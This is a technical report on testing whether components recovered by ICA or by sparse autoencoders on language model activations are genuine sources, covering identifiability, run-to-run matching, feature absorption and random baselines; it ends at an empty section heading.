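# Signal-processing tests for whether a recovered component is a genuine source

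## Mixtures, components and three meanings of genuine

Blind source separation is a family of statistical and signal-processing methods for recovering signals from recorded mixtures, without a record of the original signals or of how they mixed. Neuroscientists apply it to electrical recordings from the scalp, audio engineers to microphone recordings, and biologists to gene-expression data. Since about 2023, AI researchers have applied a closely related method to the internal activity of language models. All of these methods return a list of components, even when the input is pure noise. In the review *Independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen (2013), who developed a widely used separation algorithm, complained that scientists often report components "without any kind of validation". A component becomes interesting when it corresponds to a source, meaning a process or variable that existed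 before the algorithm ran.

### The mixing model

The standard example, which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, use to open their tutorial, is a room with two people talking at once and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

When two microphones record two speakers, the recorded values x₁ and x₂ are weighted sums of the voices s₁ and s₂ at that instant. The weights depend on how far each speaker sits from each microphone. In matrix form, x = As, where each column of the mixing matrix A lists how strongly one source reaches each microphone. The same equation applies to scalp electrodes, which each record a weighted sum of activity from many brain areas. Each column of A then shows how strongly one area's activity reaches each electrode. The model leaves out noise and time delays, which is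 a significant simplification for sound in a room.

Anyone who knew A could undo the mixing. If A is the same tutorial's matrix with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the voices have values 1 and 2, the microphones record 2·1 + 3·2 = 8 and 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. Solving these two equations recovers 1 and 2. In the blind problem, both A and s are unknown, and different pairs can produce the same recordings. Doubling the first column to (4, 4) and halving the first voice to 0.5 still gives 8 and 4. So does changing the second column to (−3, −1) and the second voice to −2, or swapping the two columns along with the two voices. Because such changes leave the recordings identical at every instant, neither more data nor a better algorithm can recover the scale, sign or order of the sources.

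Analysts usually fix the scale by convention, setting the variance of every component to one, but this leaves the sign undetermined. The product of a source and its column stays the same when the two are rescaled or flipped in compensating ways, so the first speaker still contributes (2, 2) to the microphones at that instant. An analyst can therefore report how much of a recording one component accounts for, but not how loud the speaker was. "Component 3" in one run also need not correspond to "component 3" in the next.

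### What ICA and NMF search for

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about another. It also needs them to be non-Gaussian, meaning that their distributions don't follow the usual bell curve. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than any of the variables alone. ICA therefore searches for the weighted sums of the recordings that are furthest from Gaussian, since these should be the least mixed. One measure of this distance is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean zero and variance one is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for a spiky distribution and negative for a flat one. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that the search has 2n peaks for n sources, because each source and its mirror image are equally far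 from Gaussian.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) starts from a table without negative entries, such as word counts per document or pixel brightness per photograph. It approximates the table as the product of two smaller non-negative tables, one listing parts and the other listing how much of each part goes into each document or photograph. Parts can't cancel each other, so on photographs of faces the method tends to return pieces that resemble noses and mouths. The signs of the parts are no longer ambiguous, but their order and scale are still arbitrary. Language model activations can be negative, so standard NMF can't be used on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes semi-NMF, a variant in which the parts can have either sign and only the amounts must be non-negative. Sparse autoencoders have the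 same sign constraints.

### Language model activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream. The numbers at any given point in the model are called activations.

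The individual entries of these vectors, called neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which the model represents more properties of the text than it has neurons and gives each property its own direction in the space of activations. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which such mixed neurons arise without it. If it holds, an activation vector is a mixture of far more sources than it has entries.

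A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for undoing that mixture. Bricken and colleagues wrote the decomposition as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where x is an activation vector, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is the strength of that direction on this input. The encoder computes the list of strengths, called the code, by multiplying x by a learned matrix, adding an offset and setting every negative result to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up. Training adjusts both halves to make a single sum small: the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the total of the code, where the constant λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser code. (Some later versions keep only the k largest strengths and drop the penalty.) The directions need a fixed length because otherwise, as Barez and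 colleagues explain, training could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate, cutting the penalty without making the code any sparser. From a layer of 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions, using 8 billion activation vectors.

In this report, a feature is a learned direction together with the rule for when it is active. Usage varies, and *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead calls the learned object a latent and keeps "feature" for the property of the model that the latent may capture.

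When a dictionary has more directions than the activations have dimensions, the same activation can have more than one code. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) can be written as one unit of the third direction, or as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Both codes reconstruct it perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is 1 for the first code and 1.4 for the second, so training favours the first. If the mixing matrix A is square and invertible, each activation has only one possible s. With a larger dictionary, knowing all the directions isn't enough to determine the code, and the preference for sparsity decides it. This calculation doesn't show whether the model treats the vector as one thing or two.

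### The two models side by side

| | ICA on recordings | SAE on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | x = As | x ≈ b + Df |
| Mixing matrix | square, as many components as sensors | overcomplete, usually many more directions than dimensions |
| What selects the answer | independence and non-Gaussianity | few features active on any one input |
| Coefficients | positive or negative | zero or positive |
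| Ambiguity built into the equation | order, sign, scale | order (unit length fixes the scale, non-negative codes fix the sign) |
| Data | noisy measurements of a physical scene | numbers that a program computed |
| Candidate sources | speakers, brain areas | unknown in advance |

The last two rows matter most for judging a component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the SAE using the same mathematical template as classical sparse coding, with internal activations in place of images or audio. This substitution makes components harder to verify, because someone who doubts an audio component can count the speakers in the room, but there is no equivalent check for a vector inside a language model. However, the record of activations is complete, and a researcher can rerun the model and change any number in it, which is impossible with a brain.

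The choice between independence and sparsity also affects which components are recovered. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran ICA directly on activations from three language models, using one million vectors per residual-stream layer. For each ICA component, they found the closest direction in a public SAE dictionary for the same layer, measured by cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Most components had a moderately close neighbour. Among the randomly audited components of GPT-2 Small, the lowest similarity was 0.10, the median example 0.44 and the highest 0.75. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a short span, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". If both methods uncovered the same fixed set of sources, the shorter ICA list should be contained in the longer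 SAE list, but by cosine similarity much of it is not. This comparison does not show whether the independence assumption, the sparsity assumption or both are at fault.

### Matching components between runs

Because the order of components is arbitrary, the analyst has to match the components of two decompositions before comparing them. The usual measure of similarity is again the cosine, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors' scale does not affect the result. Where sign is also arbitrary, as in ICA, the analyst takes the absolute value.

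Suppose that one run on the two-microphone data returns the columns (2, 2) and (3, 1), and a second run returns (−6, −1) and (1, 1.2). The lists look unrelated. The absolute cosines are:

| | (−6, −1) | (1, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.814 | 0.996 |
| (3, 1) | 0.988 | 0.850 |

Pairing (2, 2) with (1, 1.2), and (3, 1) with (−6, −1), gives an average absolute cosine of 0.992, against 0.832 for the other pairing. The second run found nearly the same components in reverse order, one of them with its sign flipped and twice as long. Yet the wrong pairs also score above 0.8. High cosines are common in two dimensions, where two random lines have an absolute cosine above 0.7 about half the time. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, random directions typically have cosines of a few hundredths, though the best match among thousands of them will be higher.

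An analyst comparing thousands of features needs a rule for pairing them. The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several features can then be matched to the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran it separately on the encoder vectors and the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Nearest-neighbour matching gave them almost the same fraction of shared features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this form of rule, with an adjustable threshold.

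Two features can be similar in direction, in activation or in causal effect. Suvorikova and colleagues define activation similarity as the cosine between the strengths of two features over many inputs, and causal similarity as the cosine between the changes in the model's output when each feature's contribution is removed. They prove that direction and activation can disagree completely. Two features can share a direction but never be active on the same input (decoder cosine 1, activation similarity 0), or have perpendicular directions but always be active together in fixed proportion (0 and 1). Milder disagreement can arise in ordinary cases, such as when one dictionary has a single feature where another has two with the same direction. If each of the two carries half of the original's squared strength, on separate inputs, its decoder cosine with the original is 1 but its activation similarity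 is √½, or about 0.71. Any count of "the same" features therefore depends on which similarity the analyst chose.

### Three claims

People who call a component genuine may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others at all.

The data claim is that the component is a repeatable property of the data, meaning that an equivalent analysis would return it and an analysis of noise would not. Hyvärinen comes close to this standard when he writes that what matters in practice is whether components correspond to "some real aspects of the data", even if the method's assumptions fail. The claim is modest because a component can be repeatable without being a single source. If the two speakers in the room read the same text in perfect unison at equal volume, their columns add up to (5, 3), and every recording will yield one component in that direction, which belongs to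 neither speaker.

Components can fit the data well without being separate sources or recurring across runs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports SAEs trained on points of a circle, with 4, 8 or 24 features. The features tile the circle, each active on its own arc. A single angle generates all the points, so the arcs are not separate sources. If the points cover the circle evenly, all the features can rotate together by a few degrees without worsening the fit, so a second run need not put them in the same places.

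The source claim is that the component corresponds to a separate process in the world. Independence fits this claim because, as Hyvärinen notes, physically separate entities that do not interact produce independent signals. But a separate process need not be relevant to the study. Mains hum in the electrode leads is a separate physical process that returns in every session, and neuroscientists treat it as an artefact. The claim also assumes that true underlying factors generated the data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) contrasts two fields on this point. Causal representation learning, which tries to infer hidden causes from observations, makes the assumption explicitly. Researchers who study model internals use "feature" for neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits, none of which is guaranteed to correspond to a true underlying factor.

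For a language model, "the world" needs careful definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, the outside condition it represents. A feature could be a vehicle whose content is that a passage is in Korean. The source claim about a feature is then that its activity tracks a condition of this kind outside the model.

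The use claim, which concerns the vehicle, is that the component is a variable the system itself works with, so that later steps of the computation depend on it. The question arises for brains and language models, but not for a room, which makes no use of the voices in it. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They also worried that a very powerful dictionary method might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot read out. Such a feature could be perfectly repeatable and track Korean text without error, yet play no part in what the model does. Conversely, a model may compute with a variable that matches no category a human observer would think to check.

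Definitions in the literature often combine these claims. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, so their definition includes both the source claim and the use claim. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for activations to count as a representation: they carry information, the network uses it, and the network could get it wrong. It also expresses doubt that any clear test shows whether features are real entities. Paulo and Belrose reason from one claim to another. They found that the features an SAE learns depend on its seed, the number that fixes the random start of training, and concluded that a dictionary is a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model uses. That conclusion is reasonable for a whole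 dictionary but weaker for a single feature, because one training run may find a variable that the model does use and another may miss it.

Six kinds of test bear on these claims:

1. A chance baseline is the score that random or deliberately untrained components reach on the same test, and a component that fails to beat it has gained no support from that test for any of the three claims.
2. Stability tests repeat the decomposition on the same data, with a new seed or a resampled dataset, and bear on the data claim alone.
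3. Recurrence tests look for the component in separately collected data or in a separately trained model; they support a stronger form of the data claim and lend some indirect weight to the source claim, because a common process is one possible reason for the return.
4. An independent measurement records the supposed source by other means and compares it with the component, which addresses the source claim directly.
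5. Interventions bear on the source claim when the experimenter changes the source and watches the component, and on the use claim when the experimenter changes the component, for example by ablation (removing one feature's contribution and letting the model run on), and watches the system.
6. Prediction tests ask whether the component forecasts data or outcomes that played no part in the decomposition, which bears on the data claim, and on the source claim too where someone measured the outcome separately.

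## Can the data single out one decomposition?

Every test on that list examines components that a method has already returned. An earlier check is whether the method could return only one answer given unlimited, noise-free data. This property is called identifiability, and it allows for differences in order, sign and scale, which no data can determine. Without it, two analysts with perfect recordings can get different components even if neither makes a mistake.

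### Why ICA needs non-Gaussian sources

According to Hyvärinen's 2013 review, ICA has a unique answer when the sources are statistically independent, their distributions are non-Gaussian, and the mixing matrix is square and invertible.

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian signals with mean zero and variance one, and rotate them by an angle θ:

y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

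Each new signal has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, and jointly Gaussian signals with zero covariance are independent. So y₁ and y₂ are as independent as the originals at every angle θ. If an algorithm receives Gaussian mixtures, all these angles are equally good answers, and more data will not narrow the choice.

Now let s₁ and s₂ be coin flips that take the values +1 and −1, so the pair is always at a corner of a square. Rotating by 45° moves the corners onto the axes, to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). The rotated signals y₁ and y₂ are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because y₂ must be 0 whenever y₁ is √2. The excess kurtosis is −2 for each original signal and −1 for each rotated one, so a search for the least Gaussian combination finds the originals.

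Most ICA algorithms start by whitening the recordings, recombining them so that they are uncorrelated and have variance one. The algorithm then only has to find a rotation, but if the data are Gaussian, every rotation fits equally well. If only two of ten sources are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the other eight, but it cannot separate those two from each other. Two or more returned components with bell-shaped distributions may therefore be mixtures of sources, even when the other components look sound.

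The time order of a recording can also help single out one decomposition. Hyvärinen describes methods that use each source's correlation with its own past to separate even Gaussian sources, but these methods fail when two sources have the same temporal pattern.

### Testing for independence

Failing a test of independence from the other components does little to discredit a component, because ICA often recovers sources reasonably well even when some dependence remains. Hyvärinen considers such tests "not very relevant" in practice. Two signals are independent only if f₁(s₁) and f₂(s₂) are uncorrelated for every choice of functions f₁ and f₂. This imposes infinitely many requirements, while a linear method with n sensors has only n² weights to adjust, so components estimated from real data usually remain somewhat dependent. For example, two sources may grow loud and quiet together, which correlates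 their squares even though the signals themselves are uncorrelated.

Passing doesn't help much either. The rotated Gaussian signals above pass perfectly at every angle, and at almost every angle they are mixtures.

### More directions than dimensions

Sparse autoencoders are designed without the third ICA condition. They rely on a preference for sparsity instead, which doesn't always determine a unique code, even when the dictionary is known.

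Suppose the directions are again (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each input can have two active features. The activation (0.6, 1.8) equals 0.6 times the first direction plus 1.8 times the second. It also equals the second direction plus the third. Both codes are exact and use two active features, so a limit on the number of active features cannot separate them. A penalty on total strength would again pick the code with the smaller total, which here is the second code, with a total of 2 rather than 2.4.

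The problem is that some directions lie too close together. The dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions, is 0.8 here. A classical result in sparse coding guarantees that a code with at most k active features is unique if the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for two active features. Realistic dictionaries can't meet this condition. With 40 active features, the coherence would have to be below 1/79, or about 0.013, but any set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least about 0.033.

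Uniqueness can still hold when that guarantee is unavailable. The restricted isometry property is a more direct condition, which requires every small group of directions to behave almost like perpendicular axes:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary, z is any sufficiently sparse code, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and δ is a constant below one. The condition requires the reconstruction to have nearly the same length as the code. Suppose it holds for all codes with up to 2k active features, and two codes, each with k active features, reconstruct the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and reconstructs to zero, so by the left-hand inequality the difference is zero and the two codes are the same. The example fails this condition because its two codes differ by (0.6, 0.8, −1), which has squared length 2 but reconstructs to zero.

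Verifying the property for a learned dictionary would mean checking every group of 2k directions, and there are far too many of them.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Researchers who compare two SAEs usually compare their directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two SAEs can have exactly the same directions and reconstruct equally well, yet activate different features. Their proof builds a dictionary that contains two perpendicular directions and two more that lie between them in the same plane. Either pair can reproduce any point in the plane, so one encoder can use the outer pair where another uses the inner pair. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such a dictionary. The construction also uses negative strengths. An ordinary SAE forbids these, so the inner pair could replace the outer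 pair only for points between the two inner directions.

To get a condition they could measure, Nelson and colleagues required the isometry inequality only for groups formed by pooling the features active on either of two real inputs. If two SAEs satisfy this approximate condition and reconstruct accurately, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, up to order and sign. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error. The theorem also needs varied data. For instance, no two features may always occur together, and the strengths within each active group must fill out a region of positive volume. The team corrected this last requirement after finding that the original version was too weak while formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

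They then changed a standard SAE in three steps. The baseline keeps the 40 largest strengths per input. The first change allows negative strengths, the second adds a training penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition, and the third replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. They trained each version several times with different seeds, on synthetic data and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Code overlap in the table is the number of matched features active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

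| SAE version | Code overlap, synthetic data | Code overlap, Pythia | Mean dictionary cosine, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

An overlap of 0.398 means roughly 23 of the 40 active features agree. On synthetic data drawn from random directions, the full set of changes made the codes almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia, allowing negative strengths brought the only clear gain, and the full set of changes ended slightly below the baseline, though it had the best reconstruction. The isometry penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472 when a separate sparse-coding algorithm computed the codes from the learned dictionaries, but it didn't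 help when the SAE's own encoder computed them.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees close agreement only when reconstruction is nearly perfect. The full model's error was 0.001 on the synthetic data and 0.148 on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, and say the dictionaries may also be too small.

### When the objective prefers the wrong answer

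A training objective can have a single best solution that isn't the set of underlying concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this for concepts in a hierarchy in *A is for Absorption*. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Suppose a model represents the two properties by perpendicular directions p ("starts with S") and c ("short"), each with strength one. The activation for "short" is then p + c. A dictionary with one feature for each property uses two active features, with a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary that replaces c with the combined direction (p + c)/√2 uses only one, with strength √2 and a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second. The "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "short", which the paper calls feature absorption.

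The same thing happens in real models. In an SAE trained on Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, one feature was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a supervised classifier, but it was active about five times as strongly as the main S feature usually was. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing it had little effect if the researchers first took out the part that pointed along the classifier's direction. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

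A dictionary with too few features can instead mix correlated concepts in one feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single feature on data generated from two perpendicular concepts. The first occurred on 25% of inputs, and the second occurred only alongside it, on 5%. The feature should have tracked the first concept alone, but it also included part of the second. Its cosine with the second concept was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. This mixing reduces the squared reconstruction error, because the best single line through these data is the leading eigenvector of the matrix with rows (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05), which points along (1, 0.24). A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixing, since the feature is active on the same inputs either way. If the two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature includes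 a negative component of the second.

Hedging, as the paper calls it, requires only correlated features and a dictionary too small to hold them all. To measure it in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 new features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the original directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The movement was largest in narrow dictionaries, but it was still above the random level at 65,536 features, the widest they tried. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption, so changing the size alone is not an easy remedy.

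Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that both kinds of mixing occur when a dictionary has too few features or allows too few to be active at once, and that a dictionary with enough of both will separate parents from children. They tested this on SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. With 512 features, the feature for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of the inputs beginning with "ab". That fell to 24% with 2,048 features and returned to 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features, which suggests that excessive sparsity caused it. So far the evidence comes from embedding models, and it doesn't show that larger, less sparse dictionaries would prevent absorption in the residual stream of a language model.

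Even then, a hierarchy leaves the child's direction undetermined. Peng and colleagues point out that a parent with strength z₁ and direction p, and a child with strength z₂ and direction c, can be rewritten for any λ ≥ 0:

z₁p + z₂c = (z₁ + λz₂)p + z₂(c − λp)

The new pair of features is active on exactly the same inputs as the old one. If p and c are perpendicular and λ is 1, the old and new child directions have a cosine of just 0.71. A comparison of directions would then suggest that the child has changed considerably, while a comparison of when it is active would show no change. (Absorption is the case λ = −1, which cancels the parent's strength whenever the two strengths are equal.)

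### Concepts with several valid bases

Some concepts appear to need more than the single direction assumed so far. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for concepts such as days of the week, colours and temperatures lay along curved, low-dimensional shapes called manifolds, one for each concept. When they moved an activation along one of these shapes, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape matters to the computation.

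Suppose the days lie on a circle in a plane. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane can serve as coordinates, and a pair turned by 20° describes the circle equally well. If strengths must be non-negative, four directions in a cross can serve instead. The SAE can also tile the circle with arcs, whose exact positions are arbitrary, as in the circle experiment described earlier. Bhalla and colleagues argue that differences between training runs may therefore reflect several equally valid descriptions of one object, with no feature in either run being false or uniquely correct.

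Their experiments on Llama showed a mix of the two arrangements. No small group of features accounted for a whole shape. Explained variance kept rising as they added features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the shape's dimension. To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some features that respond to the final digit and others that carry information about the decade.

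This shows that valid alternatives can exist, but not how much of the measured disagreement between seeds they explain. An analyst can check a particular case by comparing the planes that two groups of features span, rather than matching the features one by one. If the planes coincide while the directions differ, the group is repeatable but its individual features are not. If the planes are disjoint, the disagreement needs another explanation. Peng and colleagues offer a different explanation of the curved shapes, arguing that ordinary one-directional features can trace such curves if their strengths are correlated in the right way. In that case, a preferred set of directions could exist.

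### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that are often both called "identifiability". A method has statistical identifiability if any two optimal runs agree, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation or reordering. It has structural identifiability if every optimal run agrees with the hidden variables that generated the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because runs that match the same hidden variables must match each other. But runs can also agree without matching those variables. In the "short" example, the objective favours absorption, so every well-trained run could return the same combined direction and be wrong about the underlying concepts.

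Statistical identifiability can be measured by training twice and comparing the results. The same team compared two independently trained Pythia-160M models and found that running ICA on both sets of activations removed about a quarter of the disagreement that the best possible rotation would have removed. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the activations represent. Checking structural identifiability, however, requires the true variables or an assumption about how they produced the data. The paper on identifiable SAEs claims only statistical identifiability and states that it cannot claim to recover a particular ground truth.

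### Theorems about an unverified process

Some theorems show that the data can single out the true decomposition under certain assumptions. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary that satisfies a lower isometry bound, and that the data cover each combination of K features thoroughly. Under those assumptions, the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other exact dictionary that satisfies the bound can use fewer active features, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many. They add that the theorem "does not prove the existence of atomic features". It shows that if activations have this form, there is only one such dictionary.

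*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the assumed causal order. It considers a classifier whose inputs are generated from n hidden variables, and proves results for two cases. In the first, a label generates the hidden variables, as when a person decides on a digit and then draws it. If n exceeds the number of dimensions in the network's representation, the best representation is generally a nonlinear distortion of the variables, and they cannot be recovered even up to a linear transformation. In the second, the hidden variables determine the label through a smaller set of linear measurements. Sparse coding can then recover all n variables if the representation has enough dimensions to hold those measurements, the variables are sparse, and no two sparse settings give the same measurements.

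A language model choosing the next token is also a classifier, and it probably handles more concepts than it has dimensions. In this framework, whether an SAE could recover those concepts therefore depends on which story describes written text, and perhaps neither does. When two people speak in a room, an engineer can measure the voices and the mixing directly. For activations, a researcher can check reconstruction error and approximate isometry, but these are properties of the learned dictionary and don't show that a sparse set of true variables produced the activations.

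A uniqueness theorem can still make its assumptions testable. If activations were exact sparse sums of the assumed kind, any two dictionaries that reproduced them exactly, with the right number of features and the right sparsity, would have to be identical. Finding two that differed would refute the assumption. Existing SAEs can't provide this test because they reconstruct activations only approximately, and nobody knows the right number of features or the right sparsity. Peng and colleagues therefore derive predictions for dictionaries that are too small, such as the return of the "a" feature. The success of these predictions makes the assumption more credible, but activations of some other form might produce the same pattern.

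## Scores that random components also reach

A component's test score means little until the analyst knows what a worthless component would have scored. For ICA, Hyvärinen asks whether the algorithm could have returned the same component from pure noise. ICA looks for the least Gaussian directions, and in any finite sample of noise some directions look a little non-Gaussian. With 1,000 samples of Gaussian noise, the excess kurtosis along one fixed direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A search through 48 dimensions for the most extreme value will find a considerably larger one. The fair comparison for a component's kurtosis is therefore the largest value that the same search finds in noise.

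### The angle between random directions

Many tests compare directions by their cosine, which is typically about 1/√n in size for two random directions in n dimensions. If one direction is the first axis and the other is a unit vector drawn uniformly at random, the cosine is the first entry of that vector. The squares of the vector's n entries add up to one, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the squared cosine averages 1/n.

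The full distribution follows from a standard way of drawing such a vector, which is to take n independent Gaussian numbers g₁, …, gₙ and divide them by their joint length:

cos² = g₁² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

The squared cosine between two independent, uniformly random directions in n dimensions has a Beta(1/2, (n − 1)/2) distribution. For a recording with 48 electrodes, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine is 0.14, and one random pair in twenty has a cosine above 0.28 in absolute value. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, the typical cosine is 0.02.

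Analysts usually report the best match among many candidates, which is higher than a typical match. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosines between random directions are nearly normal with a standard deviation of 1/48. A dictionary of a common size has 73,728 features, and the largest of that many cosines is typically a little over four standard deviations above zero, or about 0.09.

The usual matching threshold of 0.7 is far above this baseline, but passing it rules out little because real activations are not spread evenly over all dimensions. If they all lay in a 20-dimensional subspace, any dictionary fitted to them would put its directions there too. Two random directions in that subspace have a typical cosine of 0.22, and the best match among 73,728 would be about 0.79, so even a random dictionary would pass. Real activations are less concentrated, but the example shows why the random directions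 should have the same covariance as the data.

Whitening largely solves this problem in ICA, because whitened data have equal variance in every direction. Hyvärinen's null model replaces the rotation that ICA estimates after whitening with one drawn uniformly at random. Each row of a random rotation is a uniformly random direction, so the Beta distribution applies exactly. He uses this null model in a significance test for components that recur across separate datasets.

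### Surrogate data

Pure noise is also too weak a baseline when used as the input. Surrogate data are artificial recordings that keep some properties of the real ones and destroy the rest. The simplest kind is a set of Gaussian samples with the same covariance as the data. For time series, analysts often take the Fourier transform of each channel, add the same random phase to every channel at each frequency, and transform back. This preserves each channel's power spectrum and the correlations between channels but removes most of the non-Gaussian structure that ICA relies on.

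The analyst then runs the whole procedure on each surrogate, including any selection of the best component. If none of 99 surrogates reaches the real component's score, the p-value is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. With 100 components to test, on average one would pass at that level by chance, so the comparison should use the best score in each surrogate.

A component that passes is unlikely to come from the properties that the surrogates preserved, but it may still be an artefact. Eye blinks, for example, produce large, spiky signals in scalp recordings, and these pass easily because they are far from Gaussian.

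### Planted directions that most SAEs missed

The most common score for an SAE is explained variance, which is one minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the data. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a high value means that the dictionary has found the right directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated each data point as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity:

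- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths on each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others.
- JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the smaller ones must also reconstruct the data.

In the first version of the test, every planted direction was active equally often. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a learned feature with a cosine above 0.8. In an untrained random dictionary of this size, the best match would typically have a cosine of about 0.34. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task was solvable.

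In the second version, some directions were active on 6% of inputs and others on about three in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

This second result is less surprising because almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent ones. Under the frequency distribution the team used, the most frequent 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without learning the other directions. This doesn't explain the result in the first version, where all directions were equally frequent.

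The team also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark where a direction's activity can depend on which other directions are active. With 20 active features, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the best cosine between each planted direction and any learned one averaged 0.64. For BatchTopK, the figures were 80% and 0.32. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the individual features are right, at least for these designs.

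### Dictionaries with random parts

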